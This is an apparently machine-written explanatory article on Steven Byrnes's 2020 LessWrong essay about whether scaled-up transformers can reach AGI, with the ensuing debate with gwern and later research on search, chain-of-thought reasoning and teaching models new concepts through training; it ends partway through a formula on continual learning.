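# Steven Byrnes's "Can you get AGI from a Transformer?" and the scaling debate on LessWrong

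## What Byrnes argued in 2020

The physicist Steven Byrnes posted the essay *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* on 23 July 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work that people can. A transformer is the neural network design behind GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced two months earlier. Byrnes asked whether ever larger versions of GPT-3, which he called GPT-N, would eventually become an AGI, and he leaned towards no, though he hedged heavily.

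Byrnes works on AGI safety, mostly through neuroscience and algorithms, according to *Steve Byrnes*, a profile by the research organisation Astera. In 2020 he did this work in his spare time, and he told a commenter that he had quit his other hobbies to make room for it.

GPT-3 had made the question a serious one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as a network with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, trained only to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic, and could use a new word in a sentence when given one definition of it. Across eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size.

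The pseudonymous writer gwern saw GPT-3 as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the view that known neural network designs become generally intelligent given enough size, data and computing power. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that a model trained to guess the next character can get a long way on spelling and stock phrases. Its remaining errors are in places where a person would use knowledge or reasoning, for example to tell whether a character in a story is still alive or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. To predict as well as a person, the model has to get those right too, and GPT-3, 117 times the size of GPT-2, was still improving at the expected rate. Among the ways scaling might have failed, gwern listed the possibility that abstraction needed a different architecture, so that existing models would level off however large they grew. Gwern thought GPT-3 had largely settled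 that concern, but Byrnes thought it was still open and tried to say what the missing ingredient was.

### How a transformer works

The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and adds information about the token's position. In GPT-3, each vector has 12,288 entries. The vectors then pass through the layers one after another. Each layer has two parts, both from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

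One part is self-attention, which moves information between positions. The network multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what sort of information the position holds, and the value is the information itself. Multiplying a query with a key gives a score for how well they match. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and the output is a blend of the values in those proportions:

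Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing the scores by √dₖ stops them from growing so large that training stalls. In "the jar broke because it was thin", the position for "it" can take most of its new content from "jar". In a language model, a mask blocks all later positions, so a prediction depends only on the text so far.

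The other part is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It multiplies by a matrix, sets any negative numbers to zero (called a ReLU), and multiplies by another matrix. The network adds each part's output to its input, which is called a residual connection. After the last layer, it converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again.

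Byrnes's argument depends on the distinction between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers in the matrices, which are fixed by training and store what the model has permanently learned. Activations are the vectors, queries and attention fractions, which the model computes temporarily for each input. When GPT-3 learns a new word from a prompt, only the activations change. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. The number of layers also matters to Byrnes's argument, because each token passes through 96 of them whether the task is to finish a nursery rhyme or to answer a hard question.

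### Two background claims

Byrnes began with two claims whose only purpose was to show that the answer is not an obvious yes.

The first is that some neural networks can in principle carry out any algorithm, but may do so absurdly slowly. Byrnes's example, which gwern disputed, was tree search, in which a program explores possible sequences of future moves. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero does this because engineers wrote the search into it. A generic network would have to use its parallel arithmetic to imitate a step-by-step computer, and then use that to imitate a parallel search, with perhaps a million times as much computation. Byrnes originally made the claim about deep neural networks in general, but after the dispute he narrowed it to say that any specific architecture can do some computations only extremely inefficiently.

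Byrnes's second claim answers a popular objection based on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). That essay reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit more computation beat methods built on human expertise. Chess programs won by massive search, and speech recognition improved once statistics replaced hand-coded knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Byrnes agreed with all of this, but argued that it does not mean every general method will solve every problem given enough computation. He pointed out that a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer is a general method, yet no amount of computation would let it do what a transformer does.

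The logic is sound, but the example is weaker, because gwern's essay cites plain networks of that sort doing surprisingly well on many tasks at large scale. Sutton also objected to systems that work the way researchers think their own minds work, which seems to count against using the brain as a guide. Byrnes answered that the neocortex, the brain region he credits with understanding and reasoning, runs a general method that exploits computation. He wanted to borrow the brain's learning method, not the learned knowledge that Sutton objected to building in.

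### Analysis by synthesis

The method Byrnes had in mind starts from generative models. In his usage a generative model is a piece of knowledge that predicts what one will observe if it applies. To understand an input is to search for the model, or the combination of models, that predicts it best. This is called analysis by synthesis, and a line of probability theory makes it exact. By Bayes' rule,

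P(m | input) = P(input | m) P(m) / P(input)

The denominator is the same for every candidate m, so the most probable model is the one that maximises P(input | m) P(m), which is how well m predicts the input times how plausible m was beforehand.

A smudged handwritten digit might be a 1 or a 7. Suppose, for illustration, that the model for "7" gives the image a probability of 0.008, the model for "1" gives it 0.002, and the models for the other eight digits give it almost zero. If all digits are equally common, the image is four times as likely to be a 7 as a 1. If it comes from a form on which 1s are six times as common as 7s, a 1 is more likely, by 0.012 (6 × 0.002) to 0.008.

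Byrnes took his digit example from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). MNIST is a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Schott and colleagues trained ten networks, one per digit, each able to draw its digit in many styles depending on a short code. Given an image, their system tries 8,000 random codes in each network, takes the best code from each, and refines it over 50 further steps. A network scores high if its best drawing matches the image closely without needing a very unusual code, and the system picks the digit whose network scores highest. The system tries 80,000 random codes per image, whereas the usual approach trains one network to go straight from pixels to an answer in a single pass.

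The extra work made the system more robust. Ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool with changes that no person would notice. To fool this system, an attacker mostly had to alter the image until it began to look like the other digit, which Byrnes found suggestively human. This is thin evidence for a theory of general intelligence, however, and success on MNIST often fails to carry over to harder images, according to *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019). Byrnes didn't think ten separate models would scale either. In the comments under the essay, he wrote that the world contains a combinatorial explosion of possible things, so a useful system has to glue models together and search efficiently through the ways of gluing them. He also agreed with a commenter that the generative models could themselves be deep neural networks. The difference he saw from ordinary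 deep learning was the search for the best-fitting model.

Byrnes looked for the gluing in the brain, which he pictured as a society of generative models that mostly make predictions about one another. An active "bird" model weakly predicts that "is flying" is active too. "Purple" and "jar" combine easily because their predictions are compatible or concern different things. "Stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other, so if both become active, they compete until one wins. Byrnes compared this competition to message-passing, a family of algorithms for networks of linked uncertain quantities. Each quantity repeatedly sends its neighbours an update on their likely values, given its own current state, and the network gradually settles on a consistent interpretation.

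### What he thought this processing was good for

Byrnes credited this kind of processing with four advantages, the simplest being that a longer search gives a better result. Someone staring at a photograph of a camouflaged animal may see nothing for a minute, then suddenly see the animal. A programmer looks at line 12 of a program for a few seconds before spotting the syntax error. The space of possible models is enormous, so there is always more to search.

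Generative models also run in the easy direction, from a step to its result. It is fairly simple to work out what happens if one differentiates both sides of an equation. There is no simple general way to work back from a theorem to the first step of its proof, or to work out which lenses and lasers to combine in a better microscope. Byrnes accepted that a system can learn the reverse direction too, by running the forward model many times and memorising what worked. He thought people do this with practice, and that AlphaZero does something close to it.

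A commenter doubted that generative models are easier to learn, since telling cats from dogs is easier than drawing them and most children learn it first. Byrnes replied that human recognition is itself generative, because the neocortex constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its models when the predictions are wrong. On this view, drawing is an unfair test because the generative part is imagining a new cat, and the hard part is getting it onto paper. He thought it plausible that a program able to draw any possible eye would need less information than an equally good eye detector, given that existing detectors classify certain patterns of static as eyes. This reply relies on the theory of the brain that it is supposed to support. Byrnes conceded that images were a less obvious case than mathematics or engineering, and that generative models might feel easy only because of how human brains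 work.

If the forward direction is simpler, it should also take less data to learn. Byrnes's example, the most important one for the rest of the argument, was a physics student reading about quantum capacitance, a concept from the physics of very small electronic devices. The concept is confusing at first, but after a couple of descriptions and some thought, the student has a working mental picture to build on, with few or no concrete examples. Byrnes attributed this to how much structure the student already has. The textbook's analogies indicate which existing pieces to combine, the student's other beliefs about physics rule out most wrong combinations, and the student can test each candidate against familiar cases. Learning becomes this efficient only after years of building up those pieces.

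In Byrnes's account, planning needs almost no extra machinery because it is nearly the same operation as recognising an object. To get a book into a nearly full bag, a person searches for a combination of models (ways to turn the book, ways to squash the bag) that ends with the book inside. Models that activate other models in sequence produce slow, deliberate reasoning, which he described as a crude serial computer that the brain improvises.

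Byrnes wrote that the kind of thinking he described felt necessary for AGI, but that he might be anthropomorphising. One commenter found no real case in the essay that an AGI has to think this way.

### One layer, one step

Byrnes held a "strong belief" that GPT-3 had captured human-like concepts and could combine them in a human-like way. To explain how, he hypothesized that GPT-3 learns to approximate, more or less, the brain's whole process of activating models, passing messages and settling conflicts, with a single transformer layer corresponding to a single step of message-passing.

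He supported this by matching parts of the transformer to parts of the message-passing process. Residual connections let later layers make small adjustments, as later rounds of message-passing do. Self-attention can represent a network in which each item connects to only a few others. Position information can track progress through a multi-step model. He also wrote that GPT-2 has 12 layers and GPT-3 has 96, enough for a good deal of sequential processing. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, and only the smallest has 12 layers; the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48. This error doesn't weaken the hypothesis. A larger weakness is that these similarities make it believable that a transformer could pass messages between models, but don't show whether training leads GPT-3 to do so. Byrnes said he had not thought the idea through in any detail.

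### The three objections

If the hypothesis is right, an algorithm designed to build and search generative models does so in every situation, whereas a transformer has only learned to imitate the process within the range of its training data. Byrnes based three objections on this difference.

Byrnes considered sample efficiency his most serious objection. He argued that a transformer needs far more data than a purpose-built system, so it would find it very hard, perhaps impossible, to learn or invent concepts that are not yet in common human use. He was confident that GPT-N would master quantum capacitance after reading a large amount of text that used the term. He doubted that it could use the concept properly if its training data contained just one good explanation, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept. He was referring to learning through lasting changes to the weights.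 He fully accepted that a model can quickly adapt its activations to a clever prompt, so GPT-3's use of a newly defined word is no evidence against him. He thought such adaptation would take a model only a couple of steps beyond the concepts common in its training data.

A commenter offered a tighter version of this argument, in which learning from little data means approximating Bayesian reasoning, which on such problems requires generative models. The commenter argued that a GPT-style model has to acquire each new generative model laboriously because it never learns a general method for making them. The commenter was least sure of this last step but thought analysis or simulation could check it.

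It would count against Byrnes's argument if a transformer trained on a single explanation of an unfamiliar concept and later used the concept correctly in new problems, without the explanation in its input. It would also count against the argument if a transformer came up with a new concept and built on it. Success many steps removed from the training data would be evidence against him even if the weights never changed, because he had said activations could not get a model that far.

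According to the fixed-depth objection, a transformer's finite number of layers limits how long it can search or deliberate. People can extend their abilities by thinking longer and harder, but a transformer that simulates roughly the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search can never get further than that. A fixed-depth model whose answers keep improving as it spends more time on a problem would be evidence against this objection.

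Commenters had already seen hints of this in GPT-3, which sometimes got a question right only when the prompt led it to talk through the problem in writing. Byrnes granted that this helped "to some extent". But the model starts again from the bottom layer for each new token, and he guessed that it might spend 30 layers recovering the idea it had written down, leaving too few to build on it. Someone asked why the other 66 layers would not be enough. He answered that more layers would allow more steps, but that inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, each resting on earlier ones, and there had to be a limit somewhere. If the transformer had recurrency, meaning a way to feed its results back in and continue, "maybe all bets are off".

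The last objection, about imitation, is that a transformer would be imitating brain-like inference with a different kind of information processing, so the imitation should break down in some unfamiliar cases and the model should behave bizarrely. Byrnes was "not too sure about this one", and it is the hardest of the three to test because he did not say how many such cases to expect or how bad they would be. A single strange failure proves little, since people have blind spots too. The objection would lose its force if transformers handled unfamiliar situations about as well as people do, or if they turned out not to be imitating brain-like inference at all.

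Byrnes rated his confidence in the essay as "very low" and said he had almost deleted it without posting it. (According to a note from 2023, readers should not assume that he still agrees with it.) He wrote that the three deficiencies might not matter, or that engineers might find ways around them. He left GPT-3's lack of a body, vision and any reward signal out of his case because he was looking for limits in the architecture itself. He thought these could well be important, but saw them as things OpenAI had not got around to yet. He was also considering only a narrow version of the architecture. When a commenter read him as giving an emphatic no, Byrnes replied that people could add a memory or a tree search to a transformer, or make it more recurrent, and that he would not be shocked if one of those additions filled the gaps.

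## Theorems and experiments on search and longer thinking

Byrnes guessed that a neural network would run Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), as used in AlphaZero, about a million times less efficiently than hand-written code. His guess came from a thought experiment about a generic recurrent network trained on a task that rewards such a search. He assumed that training would find the algorithm, which he called a big "if".

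### The argument over MuZero

In the comments under *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, gwern offered MuZero as a counterexample. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game and searches through that model's predictions. A commenter called LGS objected that DeepMind had written the search into MuZero by hand, so it was hardly a counterexample to Byrnes. Gwern disputed calling the search Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), since it doesn't play random games to the end, but also made two arguments that don't depend on the name.

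One was that networks can do the searching themselves. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) had built TreeQN, a network that predicts the result of each possible action, then of each action after that, a few moves deep, and passes the best values back to the start. Every step is an ordinary neural network operation, and none of it is a million times slower. Byrnes read some of the source code and replied, correctly, that people had deliberately built in the tree structure. TreeQN shows that neural operations can express a search efficiently, but his thought experiment was about a generic network that has to discover one.

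Later work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make a level unsolvable, bears more directly on discovery. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on it without search code or an explicit model of the game. The network solved more levels when given extra computation steps before moving. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of this kind and found internal plans for where the boxes would go. The network extended these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when the researchers edited a plan, the network's behaviour changed to match. So training can find a search algorithm by itself with a reasonable amount of computation. The algorithm wasn't MCTS, though, and the network's grid layout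 suited the puzzle.

Gwern also argued that a program may not need search at all when it plays. MuZero's policy is the part of its network that proposes moves directly. Gwern thought the policy's moves were almost always good enough on their own, with search correcting an occasional blunder. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) supports this. Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs on the board game Hex and found that ten times more computation in training could replace about fifteen times more computation during play. Gwern bet that a larger MuZero policy could match the searching program given "another order or three" of computing power, meaning ten to a thousand times as much.

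LGS answered with a paper that gwern had also cited, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed the search from different parts of MuZero and measured how much worse it performed. In nine-by-nine Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a bot that plays at a strong amateur level. A version that searched during training but not during play won 40%, so LGS was right that it was weaker than the bot. The two versions are about 230 points apart on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings.

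In most of the other tasks, search during play mattered much less. Across all eight tasks, the median score without it was 90% of the full program's. In Sokoban the share of solved levels fell from 97% to 85%, and in the Atari game Hero the score did not fall. The large losses were in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, where the score fell by two thirds. Hamrick and colleagues also found that looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable play, even in Go.

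None of this tests gwern's bet, because the version without search had no extra training or size to make up for the loss. MuZero ran 150 simulations per move in Go. If Jones's exchange rate for Hex also held in Go, replacing those simulations with training would take about 70 times more training computation, which is inside gwern's range, but this is a long extrapolation from one game to another. LGS also recalled that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, was not very strong without its search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated it at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated at 3,144, so LGS's description is true only by the standards of Go programs.

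### What Byrnes conceded

TreeQN made Byrnes tone down his claim. To show how far he had moved, he set out six possible views, which run roughly as follows:

1. Scaling up any deep neural network, with no change to its design, will give AGI, and this is how it will happen.
2. That would work in principle, but in practice people will adjust the design because it saves computation.
3. The adjustments are necessary.
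4. They are also substantial additions to the computation, more than adjustments.
5. Some key steps will not be matrix multiplications, ReLUs or anything similar.
6. AGI will contain nothing that resembles a deep neural network, even as one component.

Byrnes gave almost no weight to the sixth view and divided his belief among views two to five. TreeQN made him ask whether to move some weight from the fifth view to the fourth. He decided that arguing for the fifth had been pointless, since his case against GPT-N needed only the weaker claim that transformers, even slightly adjusted ones, might be the wrong design.

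He guessed that gwern held the second view, but gwern claimed to be closer to the third. The world could already afford a single training run for a model of the size that scaling laws suggested for human-level performance, hundreds of trillions of parameters or more. But gwern argued that researchers find good designs by trial and error, so they would need enough computing power for many failed runs as well.

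The two positions overlapped, but they still differed on how big the missing changes were. Once Byrnes conceded that indexing, masking and control flow count as ordinary neural network code, he thought it more likely that people would build AGI from such code. But so broad a toolkit also leaves room for many ideas that nobody has had yet, so the missing changes could still be big.

### Chess without a search program

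Four years later, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar test in chess. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), they trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from ten million human games. The model takes a position and one legal move and estimates the chance of winning after that move. To play, the program runs the model once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs.

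The training labels came from Stockfish, a chess engine that does search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion moves, or some 24 years of processor time. The researchers had moved the search from playing to training, which gwern had said was possible and Byrnes had accepted in his essay. The result weakens the guess about a million-fold penalty, if the guess is about getting the benefit of search. It doesn't show whether the transformer could have learned this well without labels from an engine that searches.

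It also leaves open whether such a network memorises good moves or calculates ahead inside its layers. The robotics researcher Eric Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he had always found it mysterious how a ten-layer network can absorb such a deep search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) had given part of the answer. They studied the transformer in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, without its search. They chose puzzles that a weaker network failed, then replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly different position. The squares where this most harmed the network's choice of move included the one where the player's second move would land. A probe, a small model trained to read the activations, correctly predicted that second move 92% of the time when there was one clear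 best line. Diogo Cruz (2025) extended the method and found that the network in some cases uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it considers more than one line of play.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which often chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line that leads up to it. When they suppressed the chosen word inside the network, the model wrote a different line that ended in a different rhyme.

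A language model can also search by writing out the search as text. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model on written records of chess, Connect Four and Hex. In one set-up, ordinary code ran MCTS and the model supplied the moves, the resulting positions and their values. In the other, the model wrote out the tree of possible moves as one long string of text, then chose a move. The model played better with either method than without search, and larger searches made it stronger still. It learned to write out the tree from examples rather than inventing the method, but a transformer was still carrying out a tree search with a feasible amount of computation.

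Board games are an easy setting for all these experiments because the rules are fixed, the whole position is visible, and a program can play millions of practice games with an exact result for each. Byrnes was worried about problems that require someone to think of useful new ideas. The AI proofs of open mathematical problems are a closer test of that than chess ratings are.

### Whether transformers track beliefs

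Byrnes's guess that GPT-3 imitates probabilistic inference is also open to experiment, at least on a small scale. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated strings of symbols from a simple machine with three hidden states. An ideal observer who sees only the symbols would keep a list b of probabilities for the hidden states and update it after each symbol x by Bayes' rule:

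b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose a simpler machine has two states and never moves between them, and it emits x with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.2 in the other. If the observer starts at 50% for each state and sees x, the products are 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives new beliefs of 75% and 25%.

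With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for this machine the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol. They then fitted a linear map from its activations to the ideal observer's beliefs, and the map reproduced the fractal. In a second process, different beliefs sometimes give the same prediction for the next symbol, so a model could merge them without predicting that symbol any worse. The transformer still represented them separately, with the information spread over several layers.

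This fits the idea that transformers learn to approximate Bayesian inference, but it only loosely matches Byrnes's "one layer, one step". In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that a single attention layer adds up evidence from many earlier symbols at once, whereas an ideal observer would go through them in order. This produces a constrained version of the Bayesian update, which later layers refine. The models were also working on the same kind of data they had trained on, where Byrnes expected the imitation to succeed.

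### Writing as extra depth

Byrnes guessed that GPT-3 would spend 30 of its 96 layers re-absorbing an idea it had just written down. In response, a commenter asked whether human working memory has the same problem. Byrnes agreed that it does, but thought people get around it by storing insights in permanent memory. He thought GPT-N would likewise need to get insights into its weights to invent his 500-insight gadget. He imagined a person noticing a glimmer of an insight in the model's output, writing 20 paragraphs that relied on it, training the model on them and repeating the process.

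Byrnes's picture of re-absorption leaves out how a transformer uses earlier tokens. When layer 20 processes a new token, its self-attention reads the keys and values that layer 20 computed for earlier tokens. These contain whatever the first 19 layers worked out at those positions, and the program normally keeps them in memory. The model therefore doesn't have to rebuild the idea from the words alone.

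This process is still limited because information only moves upwards through the layers. If the network reaches a conclusion at layer 90 while processing one token, later tokens can use it from layer 91 onwards, but not at layer 10. The conclusion can only get back to the lower layers through the tokens the model writes. GPT-3 chooses each token from 50,257 options, so a token carries at most about 16 bits, compared with a vector of 12,288 numbers inside the network. The model therefore has to spread a complicated idea over many tokens.

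Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried widening this channel in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their version of GPT-2 fed its final vector back in as the next input, which is close to the "recurrency" that Byrnes said might change everything. Compared with written reasoning, this raised accuracy from 78% to 97% on a logic task that required planning, but lowered it from 43% to 34% on school mathematics problems.

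In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps, and has a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, with a reasonable number of gates, some of which can count. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), they studied transformers that write intermediate steps before answering. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any machine with a finite number of states. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial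 time.

Suppose a ball is under cup 2 in a row of five cups. Someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, and so on for 500 swaps. A model that must answer immediately has one pass through its layers, so if it follows one swap per layer, a 96-layer model gets only to the 96th swap. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap starts with "5, 5, 4". It needs only the last position and the next swap each time, so it can continue for as long as it has room to write.

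In a single pass, however, the network can combine neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, which turns 500 items into 250, then 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. That takes nine rounds, so 500 swaps could fit into 96 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that this logarithmic growth in depth is enough. The TC⁰ result means only that a network of any fixed depth fails once the list is long enough, and even this depends on the standard conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

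The shortcut doesn't work for Byrnes's 500 insights. The swaps are all known in advance, and any two can be combined without knowing where the ball is, but the later insights don't exist until someone has had the earlier ones. Writing steps down matters much more for a task like that. But the theorems only show what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, not that training will find those weights. A model that can carry out any efficient procedure also still has to come up with the right one, which is most of the problem for general intelligence.

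### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper describing a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training an ordinary language model on problems with checkable answers, without giving it examples of good reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning followed by an answer, and a simple program rewarded correct answers and the right format. On the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 86.7%. During training, the model's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began going back to check earlier steps.

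The number of layers had not changed, so this is strong evidence against the fixed-depth objection as Byrnes first put it. But training did change the weights, so some of the gain may have come from better reasoning rather than longer reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* by adding the word "Wait" whenever a finished model was about to stop reasoning, to make it continue. With the weights fixed, accuracy on the same AIME problems rose from 50% to 57%, so longer thinking helped by itself, though much less than DeepSeek's training had.

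DeepSeek also tried MCTS but couldn't get its model to keep improving by learning from its own searches. The model broke its answers into parts and explored different continuations, and a second model judged which were promising. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but text can continue in vastly more ways. The researchers capped the number of continuations at each point to keep the search manageable, and the model then got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a good enough judge, which AlphaZero-style learning depends on. They still thought MCTS could improve answers if a good judge already existed.

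## Training experiments and research results on new concepts

Written reasoning lets a model think for longer but doesn't change its weights, and Byrnes's main objection was about the weights. In the comments under *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, he mentioned trying to get new ideas into the weights by training the model on its own outputs, but added, "I don't think that would work, but who knows."

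One commenter thought Byrnes distinguished too sharply between weights and activations. Self-attention computes its matrix of fractions afresh for each input, so the commenter treated this matrix as a set of temporary weights and suggested that a transformer is in some sense learning while it reads. Byrnes replied that this used the word "weights" in two senses, and that multiplying by a number computed from the input doesn't count as learning without further argument. In practice, the program also eventually discards the attention matrix but keeps the weights. The commenter also suggested that a model that adapts well to its input should need less training to learn the same thing permanently, and later experiments are directly relevant to this suggestion.

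### Training on one explanation

Byrnes had imagined a person writing 20 paragraphs around a new insight and training the model on them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) had the model write the paragraphs itself. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and short passages from SQuAD, a standard set of reading-comprehension questions. The model read a passage, listed its implications, trained on the passage and the list, and then answered questions without seeing the passage.

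Before any training, the small model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly from what it already knew. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5%. Adding implications the model had written itself raised it to 39.7%, and using implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, instead raised it to 46.3%. The researchers then taught the small model to write more useful implications. It wrote five versions for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained a copy of the model on each version and rewarded the version whose copy answered best. After two rounds, accuracy was 47.0%.

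Training a model on its own outputs can work, contrary to Byrnes's guess. But the results support his doubt that a single explanation is enough, because the model learned so little from the passage alone. Even the best version got more than half the questions wrong, and the passages contain facts, which are easier to absorb than a concept like quantum capacitance.

*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) tested something closer to new concepts, using 75 invented news items with five questions each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 7 × 4 = 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights did well on the questions when the item was in the prompt, but poorly after ordinary training on it. The researchers then had each model write questions about the item and answer them with the item in the prompt, and trained the model on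 the questions and answers alone. After this training, the larger models did nearly as well in mathematics and coding as they had with the item in the prompt. Training on paraphrases of the item helped little.

They also found that the models learned almost nothing from the questions and answers if the news item came just before each pair in the training text. They attribute this to the answer being easy to predict with the item in view, which leaves little error for training to correct. Textbooks usually define a concept and then use it, so a well-written explanation may be a poor way to get a concept into the weights. Byrnes was also pessimistic about this case, though for a different reason.

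*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about animals and objects. The researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so that "dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abme". Gemini was better at drawing conclusions from these facts when the documents were in its prompt than when it had trained on them. When the researchers added model-written inferences to the training documents, the trained version improved and often outperformed the prompted one.

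Questions stayed hard either way when the documents gave only one fact about a category, its parent category, and Gemini had to work out everything that followed from it. This is the closest these experiments come to learning from one exposure, although one bare sentence helps much less than a good textbook explanation.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried teaching an invented procedure, a distorted version of differentiation. Its rules turn 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin into "meep", and turn a product u · v into v · u + du · dv, where du and dv are the transformed versions of u and v. So 35ˣ · sin x becomes sin x · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep x. With only a few examples, Gemini again did better with them in the prompt than after training on them. Adding remarks about which types of function were involved improved training on eight examples when a program generated the remarks, but not when a language model wrote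 them. The researchers called this work preliminary and scored answers by their overlap with the correct text, so a nearly right formula earned credit. The evidence that models can teach themselves is therefore much weaker for procedures than for facts.

### Recalling a fact and reasoning with it

A language model trained on the fact that Lena Hart has become a Japanese citizen often can't work out who her head of state is, at least when it has to answer without writing out the steps. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) trained three open models on changed facts of this sort. The models could repeat the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. But when a question required combining the new fact with something the model already knew, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 30% of the time, against 54% when both facts came from its original training.

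The cause seems to be where training stores the new fact. The model processes the phrase "the country Lena Hart is a citizen of" in its middle layers and then looks up that country's head of state. Ordinary training stores the new fact near the output, as a word to produce, and information can't travel back to earlier layers within a single pass. Shi tested this by inserting the model's internal state for the new country at a middle layer, which raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from at most 28% to about 54%.

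Shi then added a term to the training objective. Let h be the model's internal state at the end of the phrase, and e its original state on reading the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. The term is

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

which is zero when the phrase and the name produce the same state. Accuracy rose to 71%, higher than for the model's own knowledge, without any training on two-step questions.

This small change produced a large improvement, which suggests that part of the problem Byrnes identified comes from the training method rather than the transformer. But the remedy works by copying a state that the model already has, such as its state for Japan. The model has no such state for a concept it has never encountered, and building one is the hard part of learning the concept. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Its models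 combined two facts correctly in up to 60% of test cases for one population, but never for a held-out population, even when they got both single facts right.

### Learning without forgetting

A model also has to retain a new concept as it continues to learn. When Zweiger and colleagues trained their model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reduced this problem by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has an article or a worked example in its prompt and the student doesn't. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. If P is the student's distribution over possible answers y and Q is the teacher's, the distance between them is

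D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

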